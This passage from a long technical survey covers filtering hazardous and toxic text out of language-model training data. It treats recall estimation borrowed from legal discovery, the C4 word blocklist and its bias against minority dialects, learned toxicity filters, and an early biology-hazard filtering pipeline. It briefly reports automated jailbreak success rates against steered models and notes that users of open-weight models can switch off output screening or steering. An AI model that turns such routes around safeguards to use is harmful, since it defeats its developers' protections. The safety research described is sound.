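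The plaintiffs argued that the initial keyword search had tainted the rest of the review. They wanted Biomet to run predictive coding on all 19.5 million documents, with both sides training the software. They cited research, including a 1985 study, that keyword searches find less than a quarter of relevant documents, and claimed that predictive coding finds 75% to 95%. Biomet had offered to let them add search terms, but they said they did not know the company's vocabulary well enough to suggest any. It had also offered to hand over the rest of the 2.5 million documents, except legally privileged ones, so they could check its selection. This check could have revealed the software's errors, but not relevant documents that the keyword search had excluded.

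Biomet objected mainly to the cost. It had already spent about $1.07 million, expected a total of $2 million to $3.25 million, and estimated that starting again would cost millions more. The plaintiffs replied that Biomet had taken a risk by starting before the courts had combined the cases, despite warnings from some of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

Judge Robert Miller ruled for Biomet. He considered whether Biomet had met its discovery obligations, not which method was better. The federal rules limit discovery to what is proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit has to justify the burden. Miller found no source for the plaintiffs' 95%, and traced their 75% to a target that the defendants in another case had only proposed. He wrote that Biomet's samples suggested a new search would find "a comparatively modest number of documents", and said the plaintiffs could have a new search if they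 paid for it.

The midpoint estimate of 147,000 missed documents is hard to call modest when the keywords had kept only about 228,000 relevant ones. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2013) also criticised the court for neglecting recall. The order notes that Biomet's approach had identified 16% of the collection, far more than the 2.47% that could be relevant, but the number of documents kept does not show whether they were the right ones. (The 16% is puzzling in any case, since 3.9 million is 20% of the collection and 2.5 million is 13%.)

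Proportionality might still have favoured Biomet. According to Backstop, Biomet put the extra vendor charges at $2 million, which comes to about $14 for each relevant document the keywords had rejected. A judge could reasonably find that too much if the missing documents mostly repeated what the plaintiffs already had. In *Proportionality, Not Perfection, Is What Matters*, the law firm Winston & Strawn defends keyword culling on such grounds and warns that if it were banned before predictive coding, lawyers could use search terms in few cases. Grossman and Cormack advise against culling first if cost is no obstacle. If culling is unavoidable, they recommend very broad keywords, since the software can process far more documents than people can.

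### The elusion test

Biomet's check on the rejected documents was an elusion test. In such a test, reviewers read a random sample of the documents a search discarded. The share that are relevant, called the elusion rate, is used to estimate how many relevant documents were missed in total. The law firm Sidley reports a special master's decision that puts the usual sample at 1,000 to 2,400 documents. The sample in that decision includes both documents that matched no search term and documents that reviewers rejected after a match, so it measures the losses of the whole process, whereas a sample of unmatched documents alone would measure only the losses caused by the keywords.

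ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size* gives a typical example in which reviewers find 3 relevant documents in a sample of 1,078 from the discard pile. This puts the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, between 0.06% and 0.81% with 95% confidence. The pile would then contain 60 to 810 missed documents, and recall would be between 83% and 99%, a range lawyers can often work with.

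The same test tells a developer much less about the invented corpus from the earlier sections. The blocklist missed *m* = 20,000 hazardous documents among the *N* = 367,652,000 it did not flag. The probability that a random sample of *n* = 3,000 contains none of them is

$$P(0) = \left(1 - \frac{m}{N}\right)^n \approx e^{-nm/N} = e^{-0.163} \approx 0.85$$

The developer would therefore have about an 85% chance of finding no missed documents. Finding none in a sample of *n* shows, with 95% confidence, only that the elusion rate is below roughly 3/*n*. Here that limit is 0.1%, or about 368,000 missed documents. Since the blocklist caught 380,000, its recall could be anywhere from 51% to 100%.

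Biomet's test worked better because relevant documents were much more common. Backstop infers that the company sampled a little over 4,000 rejected documents, of which about 40 would have been relevant. A sample of 4,000 from the invented corpus would contain 0.2 hazardous documents on average. To estimate the number of missed documents to within about 20%, a developer would need to find about 96 of them, which would mean reviewing about 1.8 million documents. At a minute each, that is nearly 15 years of work for one person. Reviewers' false finds would also outnumber the real ones. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless document in a thousand hazardous, a sample of 3,000 would produce three false finds, and the developer would conclude that the blocklist had missed 368,000 documents.

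### Sampling where the misses are likely to be

The organisers of TREC faced the same difficulty. Their guidelines describe a collection of 7 million documents with 700 relevant ones and enough money to judge 1,000. A single relevant document in a random sample of that size would put the estimate at 7,000 relevant documents, ten times too high. TREC therefore gave documents a higher chance of selection if any competing system ranked them highly. Each relevant document in the sample then counts as 1/*p* documents, where *p* was its chance of selection, so the uneven sampling does not bias the estimate.

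A developer can use the classifier's scores in the same way. Suppose the 1% of unflagged documents with the highest scores, about 3.7 million, contain 16,000 of the 20,000 missed hazardous documents. A random sample of 2,500 from this group would contain about 11 hazardous documents, and the developer could estimate from them that the group holds between 8,000 and 29,000. Scoring all 368 million unflagged documents would use the compute that the cascade was meant to save, but the developer can score a random million instead. About 54 of these would be hazardous, and under the same assumption reviewers would find about 44 of them by reading the 10,000 documents with the highest scores.

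This approach works only for misses that the classifier scores highly. If the other 500 of the 3,000 documents came from the remaining 99% and none were hazardous, that 99% could still contain up to 2.2 million hazardous documents at 95% confidence. A text in code words that both filters overlook would probably be in that 99%. A differently built classifier, or an expert who searches for unfamiliar names as Blair and Maron did, could find some of these texts, but neither would give an upper limit on how many remain. A labelled test set collected from other sources, as in the biology pipeline of O'Brien and colleagues, can't provide that limit either.

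Lawyers can also tolerate lower recall than developers can. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study asked for 75% recall, which would leave 100,000 hazardous documents in the invented corpus. If ten emails establish the same fact, a lawyer needs only one or two of them. A developer who removes nine of ten texts that describe the same procedure still leaves one for the model to learn from, although fewer repetitions probably make the procedure harder to learn.

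## The word list that filtered the C4 web corpus

The keyword searches in those lawsuits failed mainly by missing relevant documents. A well-known blocklist in language-model training had the opposite fault, removing a great deal of harmless text. The developers of T5, a 2019 language model, used it because they needed a large body of clean English for training.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how its developers built the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, or C4. They started with the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed pages with fewer than five sentences, pages with a curly bracket (a sign of computer code), and pages with even one match to a public list of obscene terms. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as material unlikely to help with the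 tasks they were studying, and did not give safety as the reason for the word list.

The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to filter search suggestions and recommendations, according to its *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012). Shutterstock chose terms by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?", admitted that the answers were subjective, and invited the public to add more. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025) counts 403 English entries, and the list's entries range from single words to five-word phrases.

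The rule required no labeled examples or trained model, and looking up 403 terms takes almost no compute per page. Anyone can also read the list, dispute an entry and rerun the filter, which is how outsiders later learned what it had removed. But Shutterstock had designed the list for autocomplete, where a user can still type a harmless word that the system doesn't suggest. C4's filter discarded a whole page for one harmless use of a listed word.

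### What the list removed

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) produced a second version of C4 with every rule except the blocklist to examine the difference. The other rules had cut 1.1 billion pages to 395 million, and the blocklist cut these to 365 million. The blocklist removed 7.6% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430.

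Dodge and colleagues took a random sample of 100,000 removed pages and used a clustering algorithm to sort them into 50 groups with similar vocabulary, giving more weight to rare words. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care. The 31% can't be read as the list's precision, because some of the other groups contained hate speech, which the list was also meant to catch, and a page's group is weak evidence of whether that page was offensive. Still, the list clearly removed many pages that its users didn't mean to exclude.

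The list also removed documents mentioning some identity groups more often than others. Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 patterns that mention identity groups and calculated how much more often each appeared in removed documents than chance would predict. Mentions of sexual orientation had the strongest association with removal, ahead of race and ethnicity. They read a sample of 50 removed documents and found that 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several were about same-sex marriage or relationships. Most of the sample was therefore material the list was meant to remove, but the list also removed ordinary writing about gay people from the training data.

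For dialect, they used a model that assigns a text to one of four varieties of English.

| Variety assigned by the model | Share of pages the list removed | Share of the finished corpus |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 0.07% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 0.09% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 97.8% |
| Other | 7.2% | about 2% |

The first two varieties were already very rare. By these figures, African American English would have made up only about 0.11% of the corpus without the list. The labels are uncertain because the dialect model was trained on geolocated tweets and census data, and it may have mistaken some coarse or informal pages for dialect. Neither point explains the gap between removal rates of 42% and 6%. The overall loss of 7.6% does not reveal that gap, and a general benchmark score would not either.

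T5's developers also derived its vocabulary of word pieces from the filtered text, so the model has no single token for "sex" and splits the word into "s" and "ex".

Even so, some text containing listed words remained in C4. Knowing Machines' *9 Ways To See A Dataset* cites a Washington Post investigation that found "swastika" more than 72,000 times in the corpus, although the word is on the list. Someone may have added it after 2019, since the list was open to changes. A more basic problem, which Dodge and colleagues point out, is that people can write hateful or lewd text without using any of the listed words. They recommend against using blocklists to build corpora from the web.

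### What later developers did

Developers since C4 have handled word lists in several ways. *MADLAD-400* (2023), a corpus in several hundred languages, uses a Chinese list made up mostly of strings typical of pornographic websites instead of ordinary words. Such strings have few innocent uses, although the list also includes "xoxo". *Fietje* (2024), which describes a Dutch language model, kept the one-match rule and ambiguous words such as "zak", which can mean a bag, and "pleuritis", a curse that is also the medical name for an inflammation around the lungs. The developer accepted the loss of harmless text because the model had already been pretrained and needed only a smaller amount of high-quality text. For later versions, the developer planned to refine the list and add an automatic classifier or other measures.

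Elsewhere, word lists have become one filter among several. *Position* describes counting "dirty words" to find adult sites missing from a list of blocked web addresses. Shutterstock's list has a successor, *LDNOOBW V2*. Its compiler found that the original was no longer maintained and merged many other lists into one with more than 50,000 words in 75 languages. The compiler still wanted native speakers to review the words.

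It is hard to tell how common word lists still are. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found lexicons or other hand-written rules in only three entries: C4 (with T5), Falcon and Gemma. Gemma's report mentions only "heuristics", which need not include a word list. Four entries used a toxicity classifier. Ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, had no description of a harm filter, so the number using word lists could be higher.

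Stranisci and Hardmeier also ran Shutterstock's list on web pages from August 2024, looking only at sentences that named a person with an entry in the database Wikidata. The list flagged 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. For people from formerly colonised countries or from minorities in Western countries, it flagged 3% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. These rates are lower than C4's 7.6% partly because the test removed single sentences, whereas C4's filter removed whole pages. Some of the difference between women and men, though probably not all of it, was intended, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the study's filters removed.

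The most frequent matches show the problem with filtering on single words. For Shutterstock's list, they included "sex", "nude" and "dick", which is also a man's name. For a second list, meant to catch hate speech, they included "slave" and "married to". That list would remove sentences from wedding announcements and histories of slavery.

### Several matches, density and specific terms

Length makes ambiguous words more damaging. Suppose harmless text contains a listed word once in every 10,000 words on average, scattered at random. A page of *n* words then has λ = *n*/10,000 expected matches, and the chances of at least one and at least two are

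$$P(\geq 1) = 1 - e^{-\lambda} \qquad P(\geq 2) = 1 - (1+\lambda)e^{-\lambda}$$

The table compares these two rules with a density rule that flags pages with more than one match per 1,000 words.

| Length of harmless page | Flagged by one match | Flagged by two matches | Flagged by density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 words | 3.9% | 0.08% | 3.9% |
| 1,400 words | 13% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 20,000 words | 86% | 59% | almost never |

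Requiring two matches nearly eliminates accidental flags on short pages but still removes most books. The density rule keeps the books, but it removes a short page for a single match and misses hazards in long documents. If an otherwise harmless document of 20,000 words contains 400 words of dangerous instructions with ten listed terms, the density is about 0.6 matches per 1,000 words and the document passes.

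A better rule is to cut the document into blocks of 500 words and flag it if any block has two matches. This would catch the instructions and flag only about 5% of the harmless 20,000-word documents. O'Brien and colleagues similarly split long documents into chunks for their classifier.

In practice, matches cluster within pages. A page about determining the sex of newborn calves repeats the word "sex" in every paragraph and would easily reach a threshold of two matches. Counting each term only once solves that problem, but not the larger one that pages on a subject use many related terms. An article on sexual health will contain several different listed terms, and so will an article on nerve agents. Requiring more matches clears pages that contain a listed term by accident, but still flags pages that share a subject with the hazardous text.

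Weighting the terms takes account of how much each one reveals. A natural weight for term *t* is

$$w_t = \log \frac{P(t \mid \text{hazardous})}{P(t \mid \text{harmless})}$$

and the filter adds up the weights of the terms it finds. In the invented corpus, where one document in a thousand is hazardous, a specialist term that occurs in 30% of hazardous and 0.01% of harmless documents has a precision of 75% on its own. A broader term that occurs in 60% of hazardous and 2% of harmless documents has a precision of 3%. A one-match list treats them alike, and the broader term then contributes 8 million false positives against the specialist term's 40,000. The specialist term also misses 70% of the hazardous documents, however, so a list of such terms needs many of them.

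Estimating the weights requires labelled documents of both kinds, whereas the main advantage of a plain list is that it needs none. A weighted list is close to fastText with a hand-picked vocabulary. Weighting words by rarity alone needs no labels, but it is a poor substitute because a rare word may be a misspelling or the name of a village.

The remaining repair is to drop ambiguous terms. *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) did this for a list in five languages. Its automatic search had produced words such as the Italian "avvitare", which can refer to sex but usually means to screw something in. Native speakers then kept only the unambiguously profane terms, leaving 203. Pruning like this raises precision but lowers recall, and it cannot add terms that the list lacks.

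### From swear words to weapons text

Technical vocabulary seems much better suited to a blocklist. The name of a nerve agent rarely has a second meaning, and it doesn't vary much with the writer's dialect. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* searched training data with a hand-made list of dangerous chemical agents. The list came from a book that contained synthesis instructions and had been freely available online, so a filter using it would easily find that book.

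A blocklist of pathogen and toxin names would also flag many harmless pages. A swear word causes a false positive when the page uses it in another sense, but the name of a pathogen or toxin can cause one even when the page uses it literally, because the page may be about treatment. Doctors inject botulinum toxin for muscle spasms, vets vaccinate cattle against anthrax, and some of the first chemotherapy drugs were close relatives of mustard gas. Removing ambiguous terms from the list doesn't help, since these terms are not ambiguous. A vaccination guide differs from a hazardous document in what it teaches, but both can contain the same terms from the list.

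The harmless text removed would therefore come mostly from medicine and public health, much as the harmless text removed from C4 came disproportionately from particular groups of writers. A developer could report that a list removes 1% of a corpus even though it removes half of the virology text. Comparing the filtered and unfiltered text, as Dodge and colleagues did, would show the removal rate for each subject.

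How much this matters depends on what happens to flagged documents. C4's developers deleted them without another check. In a cascade, a second filter can return the vaccination guide to the corpus, so a false positive from the blocklist mainly adds compute. The second filter may need more compute than estimated earlier, because the flagged pages in C4 were 2.8 times as long as the average page. If the same held for the invented corpus, running a 7-billion-parameter classifier on the flagged 8% of documents would take about 5% of a training run's compute, rather than 1.8%. A density rule would reduce this because it flags fewer long documents.

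A second filter can't make up for terms that are missing from the list, and merging lists may not add many. *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) combined Shutterstock's 403 terms with a list of 958 and got only 965, so all but seven of the shorter list's terms were already on the longer one. Lists that overlap this much will also tend to omit the same terms. Someone also has to notice and add each variant spelling. The Chinese list in *MADLAD-400*, for example, contains "caoporn" and eight variants. Besides their standard names, chemicals have trade names, laboratory codes, abbreviations and translations, and a list compiled from English research papers may lack many of these.

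## Learned toxicity filters: scores, thresholds and side effects

A classifier trained on labelled examples can in principle make distinctions that C4's word list could not. To detect toxic language (insults, threats, obscenity and hate speech), researchers have mostly used the Perspective API, an online service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Jigsaw trained it on forum comments labelled by human raters. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion.

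Jigsaw's Perspective API gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese et al., 2021) points out that the score estimates how likely a text is to be toxic, not how severe the toxicity is. A comment that scores 0.7 is rated more likely to be toxic than one that scores 0.5, but it need not be nastier. Jigsaw's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

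Learned toxicity classifiers only partly replaced word lists. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 well-known language models and records a toxicity filter for four of them. Of those four, only Google's LaMDA used a classifier. Most of the evidence on learned toxicity filters therefore comes from research experiments.

### Lists, scores and thresholds

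Longpre and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on differently filtered versions of C4. They started from C4 without its blocklist applied, so they could compare Shutterstock's list with Perspective on the same text. They measured how often each model generated toxic text, how well it identified toxic text after fine-tuning on labelled examples, and how well it answered questions on other subjects. They also tested a quality filter, a classifier that scores how closely a text resembles Wikipedia, books and selected websites. The table gives average changes relative to a model trained on the unfiltered text.

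| What the filter removed | Text kept | Toxic output | Identifying toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 98% | 0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Above 0.9 | 95% | −9% | −0.9% | −0.7% |
| Above 0.7 | 86% | −24% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Above 0.5 | 76% | −35% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Above 0.3 | 61% | −52% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| Pages with a listed word | 79% | −26% | −1.8% | not given |
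| The least toxic text | 92% | +16% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| The lowest-quality 9% | 91% | +7% | −0.1% | +2.5% |
| The lowest-quality 54% | 46% | +10% | +1.8% | +0.7% |

The word list removed 21% of the text and reduced toxic output about as much as a Perspective threshold of 0.7, which removed only 14%. On the Pile, a collection of books, research papers, code and web pages, the list removed 29% of the text, and a threshold of 0.5 had nearly the same effect while removing 19%. The learned score therefore removes less text for a similar reduction in toxic output. But the comparison favours Perspective, because Longpre and colleagues also used it to judge the models' output. Any kind of abuse it misses would stay in the training text and not be counted in the results.

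The small changes in the table are uncertain because Longpre and colleagues give two sets of scores for the unfiltered C4 model, which differ by up to 2% on a single identification test, though hardly at all on average. The steady decline as the threshold falls is better evidence than any one row. Longpre and colleagues also note that question answering may have worsened partly because the models had less text to learn from.

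Quality filtering had the opposite effect on toxic output, because low quality and toxicity are different properties. Books scored high on quality but contained the most profanity of any source, and the toxic documents in C4 were 2.5 times as long as average. Biomedical papers, academic papers and code scored low on quality. Developers therefore can't assume that a quality filter leaves the amount of hazardous text unchanged or removes only worthless text.

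### When the score improves more than the text

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the published C4. This corpus had already been filtered with the blocklist, and only 0.6% of its documents had a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher. The team used much lower thresholds, the strictest of which removed 78% of the documents.

*RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) is a benchmark that measures toxic output using 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model continues each opening 25 times, and the result is the share of openings with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5 on Perspective.

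| Training text | Documents kept | Toxic after a harmless opening | Toxic after a toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 as published | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |
| C4 as published, with output screening | 100% | 5% | 31% |

Filtering the training text helped, but screening the output of the unfiltered model worked better. Welbl and colleagues checked each continuation with a separate classifier and generated another if it was rejected, up to four in all. Combining output screening with the strictest training filter brought the rates down to 1% and 8%. But users of an open-weight model can switch off output screening.

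Human raters agreed that the filtered models were less toxic on average. But after the strongest interventions, they judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Toxic text had become rare in the output, so false positives made up a larger share of the high scores. Among the high-scoring continuations from the most heavily filtered model, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who kept lowering the threshold until those scores disappeared would mainly remove harmless text, including text about gay people.

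The raters were not a perfect standard either. Their agreement was 0.49 on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means complete agreement.

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, rose to about the level of an unfiltered model a third of its size. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Some of this decline may be because the filter removed 78% of the documents. But loss rose by 34% on text that Perspective rated toxic and by only 7% on the least toxic text, so which documents were removed also mattered.

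Filtering also worsened predictions on some harmless subjects more than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well (losses of 3.414 and 3.412), while the filtered models did worse on actresses. Among the ethnic groups tested, filtering raised the loss most on text about Hispanic Americans, which the unfiltered model had predicted best. Filtering also hurt predictions of tweets in African American English more than those in White-aligned English. C4's word list had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, and the learned filter added to that problem.

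A small change in average loss does not prove that every subject has survived. Welbl and colleagues prove this for output screening. If a screen accepts at least a share ε of what a model writes, then on documents of *n* tokens it raises the loss per token by at most

$$\Delta L \le -\frac{\ln \varepsilon}{n}$$

With ε = 1% and *n* = 500, the limit is about 0.009. A screen could reject every text that mentions an actress and barely change the loss. They warn that filtering training data raises similar concerns.

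### Labels that mistake dialect for abuse

Perspective's scores also exaggerated a difference between dialects. When Welbl and colleagues prompted the strictest model with tweets, Perspective rated at least one continuation toxic for 22% of prompts in African American English and 14% of those in White-aligned English. Human raters read 100 continuations per setting and found similar levels of toxicity for the two dialects.

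Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, compared non-toxic tweets in African American English with versions that had the same content in White-aligned English. They took OpenAI's GPT-2, which was already pretrained, and applied four methods of making it less toxic, rather than filtering pretraining data. All four methods used labelled comments.

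They measured the harm as perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. One technique, GeDi, steers the model with a second, smaller model trained on the labelled comments. Without GeDi, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At GeDi's strongest setting, it was almost 400 times as high. Another technique raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that named a minority.

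Xu and colleagues give two causes of these false positives. Raters who don't know a dialect misread it as abusive, and because much real abuse targets minorities, the names of these groups appear unusually often in the toxic examples. A classifier can therefore learn to associate "gay" or "Muslim" with toxicity. That association holds in the training data, but it leads the classifier to flag harmless text, such as a gay couple's wedding announcement. More data collected in the same way would not fix these errors.

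### Scoring documents by what might follow them

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, found a way to score documents without labelled comments. They wrote short statements typical of the rhetoric they wanted to remove, such as "Antifa is anti-American." They then appended each statement *t* to an excerpt from the start of each document *d*, and a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on unfiltered web text, calculated how probable the statement was in that position. The document's score is its highest result:

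$$s(d) = \max_t \log p(t \mid d)$$

A racist slogan is more likely to follow a racist essay than a cake recipe, and Ngo and colleagues scored documents by this kind of likelihood. They ran a blocklist first and then removed documents that scored above −4.0, which cut the corpus by 3.7%.

Eleven people from their company, Cohere, read a sample of documents. They judged 9.4% of the high-scoring documents harmful, compared with 0.66% of the rest. Another 5.9% of the high-scoring documents discussed or opposed harmful views, and 83% were harmless. If the high-scoring group was the top tenth of the corpus, as Ngo and colleagues describe it, its recall was

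$$\frac{0.1 \times 9.43}{0.1 \times 9.43 + 0.9 \times 0.66} \approx 61\%$$

with a precision of 9.4%. The final threshold removed fewer documents, so its recall was probably lower.

This method also wrongly removed pages because of their subject. For example, the statement about Antifa led it to remove a news site's rules asking readers to keep their comments civil and free of hateful material. Perspective gave low scores to most of the removed text, so the two methods measured different things. Maximum toxicity, as measured by Perspective, was 0.93 for a model trained on unfiltered text, 0.88 with the blocklist and 0.78 with both filters.

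How much filtering harms other abilities is less clear. Accuracy at guessing the last word of a passage fell from 68.0% to 62.2% with the blocklist, but was 67.5% with both filters. This is surprising because the second filter only removed more text. Ngo and colleagues conclude that the second filter improved the corpus, but variation between training runs might explain the result.

The method seems a poor fit for weapons text because it relies on a document and a slogan expressing the same opinion, and laboratory protocols don't express opinions. A developer would have to use factual statements instead of slogans, and the scoring model would need enough subject knowledge to score them as plausible. Models with 128 million and 355 million parameters couldn't do this reliably even for political rhetoric.

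### Toxic text as training in self-control

A model trained without abusive text may have trouble recognising abuse, though two studies found only modest losses even with their strictest filters. In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, the strictest threshold reduced performance on the hardest identification test from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity classifier on their models' internal representations, and its F1 fell from 0.78 to 0.73 with the strictest filter.

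In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether the loss makes later safety measures less effective. They trained one-billion-parameter models on the same amount of clean text, about 20 billion tokens of C4, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, so that these made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training text.

They then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. The most effective was steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal activations that separates toxic from harmless text and shifts the activations away from the toxic side as the model generates text. They also tried a written instruction, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives the average toxicity of the output, from 0 to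 100, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets.

| Treatment | Trained on C4 only | Trained with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Written instruction | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| DPO | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

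Without treatment, the model trained with 4chan data was more toxic than the C4-only model, but it was less toxic after every treatment. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4-only model with strong steering, and its loss rose much less. The benefit was negligible for supervised fine-tuning, and the advantage with weak steering was smaller on a second set of prompts (20.1 against 24.8). Steering became less effective when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data, though it still worked better than on the C4-only model.

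Li and colleagues explain this by how a network stores concepts. A network has fewer dimensions than concepts to represent, so the directions for different concepts overlap. They measure the overlap of concept *i* as

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length one. In a toy network with 12 concepts and 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped more with the others, and the overlap shrank as the network saw more examples. If toxicity is rare in training, pushing against its direction also disturbs unrelated concepts.

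The evidence for this is thinner in the full-size models. Simple classifiers attached to parts of the network identified toxicity more accurately in the model with the most 4chan text, but the average gain was only about one percentage point. With strong steering, an automated attack succeeded on 38.5% of 200 harmful requests against the 4chan model and 46% against the C4-only model, a difference that could be due to chance. Li and colleagues also judged toxicity with Perspective, so its errors affect the results, but the gap under weak steering is too large to dismiss.

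Other researchers keep the information in toxic text but change how it is presented. The filter in *Safety Pretraining* uses the higher of two classifiers' scores, which amounts to parallel flagging. A language model then rewrites harmful passages with context about their dangers, and turns the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses to help. The developers also insert a tag before harmful passages so that the model can learn to steer away from them. Together these measures cut the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this result does not show how much filtering contributed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) goes further by adding synthetic text meant to improve a model's behaviour, and reports that the rest of the corpus does not obviously need special filtering.

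### Filtering a manner and filtering knowledge

The problem with labels probably carries over to hazard filters. A toxicity classifier learned to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, and a hazard classifier can likewise learn to treat a pathogen's name, or scientific prose in general, as a sign of hazard. O'Brien and colleagues, whose expert-labelled examples were nearly all research papers, wrote prompts for a language model to rewrite scientific documents as lectures or exams. The lecture prompt includes an instruction to keep the technical terms, numbers and findings. Training on the same facts in several styles should weaken the link between style and label, provided the harmless examples also come in those styles.

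Perspective has been used both to filter text and to evaluate the results, which can leave its errors undetected. A hazard classifier's blind spots can't be found from its own scores either, so experts need to read some of the documents, including harmless ones on closely related subjects.

The loss of ability to recognize toxic text may not carry over to filters for weapons knowledge, because toxicity is a manner of writing and weapons knowledge is largely a body of facts. A model can be insulting with ordinary words, so removing insults from its training text only makes them less likely. Even the model trained on the cleanest 22% of C4 produced text that Perspective scored as toxic for 17% of harmless prompts. By contrast, a model can only guess at a specific technical fact if no training document states it or allows the model to infer it.

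Developers also want a model to understand abuse without producing it, and steering relies on that understanding, whereas they want the model to be unable to help with weapons. The results of Li and colleagues also support treating the two cases differently when an attacker is involved. Without steering, their 4chan model was more toxic than the C4-only one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering off. Doing so can't recover a fact the model lacks.

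This argument would be weaker if, for example, a model needed weapons knowledge to recognise a dangerous request. If a user pastes in a hazardous document and asks for help, a model without that knowledge might miss the danger but still be able to use the document. The section on medical text covers an experiment on whether filtered models can still learn to refuse.

Models might also be able to reconstruct the missing facts from the science that remains. Filtering would then only make hazardous answers less likely or less accurate, much as it does with insults, and the problem would probably grow as models got better at reasoning. The argument is also weaker where the danger lies in a skill, such as writing malicious software, which relies mostly on ordinary programming that no developer would remove from the corpus.

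The most direct test would repeat Li and colleagues' experiment with hazardous documents instead of 4chan posts, ideally using a harmless subject as a stand-in. The case for removing the knowledge would be much weaker if models trained on more text about the subject learned to refuse questions about it more reliably, and kept refusing after an attacker fine-tuned them.

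## A blocklist followed by a classifier: the Deep Ignorance pipeline

O'Brien and colleagues filtered out knowledge rather than a style of writing. They used a blocklist followed by a fine-tuned classifier to remove biology text from a training corpus, then trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on the rest. They published enough numbers to check much of the arithmetic in earlier sections against a real cascade.

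The examples of hazardous text here are harmless stand-ins, 24,453 biology papers that the WMDP benchmark's developers had collected on the topics of their questions. The developers had also collected 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter was meant to remove text like the first group and keep text like the second.

### From 15,231 papers to 6,178 terms

O'Brien and colleagues gave the 15,231 hazardous papers in their training set to Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta, and asked it for scientific terms that rarely appear in general text. In a second pass, the same model judged whether each term, on its own, was relevant to biological risk. To remove terms that were too common in general biology, the researchers then kept a term only if at least 40% of the papers containing it were hazardous. They chose this cutoff by trying several values on a validation set. The final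 list had 6,178 terms.

The cutoff is stricter than it appears because the training set held about four harmless papers for every hazardous one. A term passes only if it is at least roughly two and a half times as common in hazardous papers as in harmless ones. The comparison covers only scientific literature, so it doesn't show how a term is used on the open web.

The paper prints a random sample of 100 terms. Some name viruses or groups of viruses. Others name immune cells and proteins, laboratory cell lines, standard reagents and kits, or ordinary medical conditions, and one names a whole research field. The prompt told Llama to leave out words that the Covid-19 pandemic made common, but the sample includes the plural of one of those words. Finding two terms like these in a document is good evidence that it is biomedical but much weaker evidence that it is hazardous.

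With its threshold of two matches, the blocklist escalated 8.42% of the pretraining documents (34.5 million) and 9.36% of the documents (8.3 million) for annealing, the short final phase of training on more specialised text. The annealing share is higher probably because academic papers supplied 23% of the annealing text.

### The classifier and its two thresholds

The second stage is ModernBERT-Large, which O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned on 198,184 labelled documents.

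| Source of training documents | Hazardous | Harmless | Share hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original papers and other expert-labelled texts | 15,231 | 59,041 | 21% |
| Papers rewritten as lectures, articles or exams | 45,801 | 18,575 | 71% |
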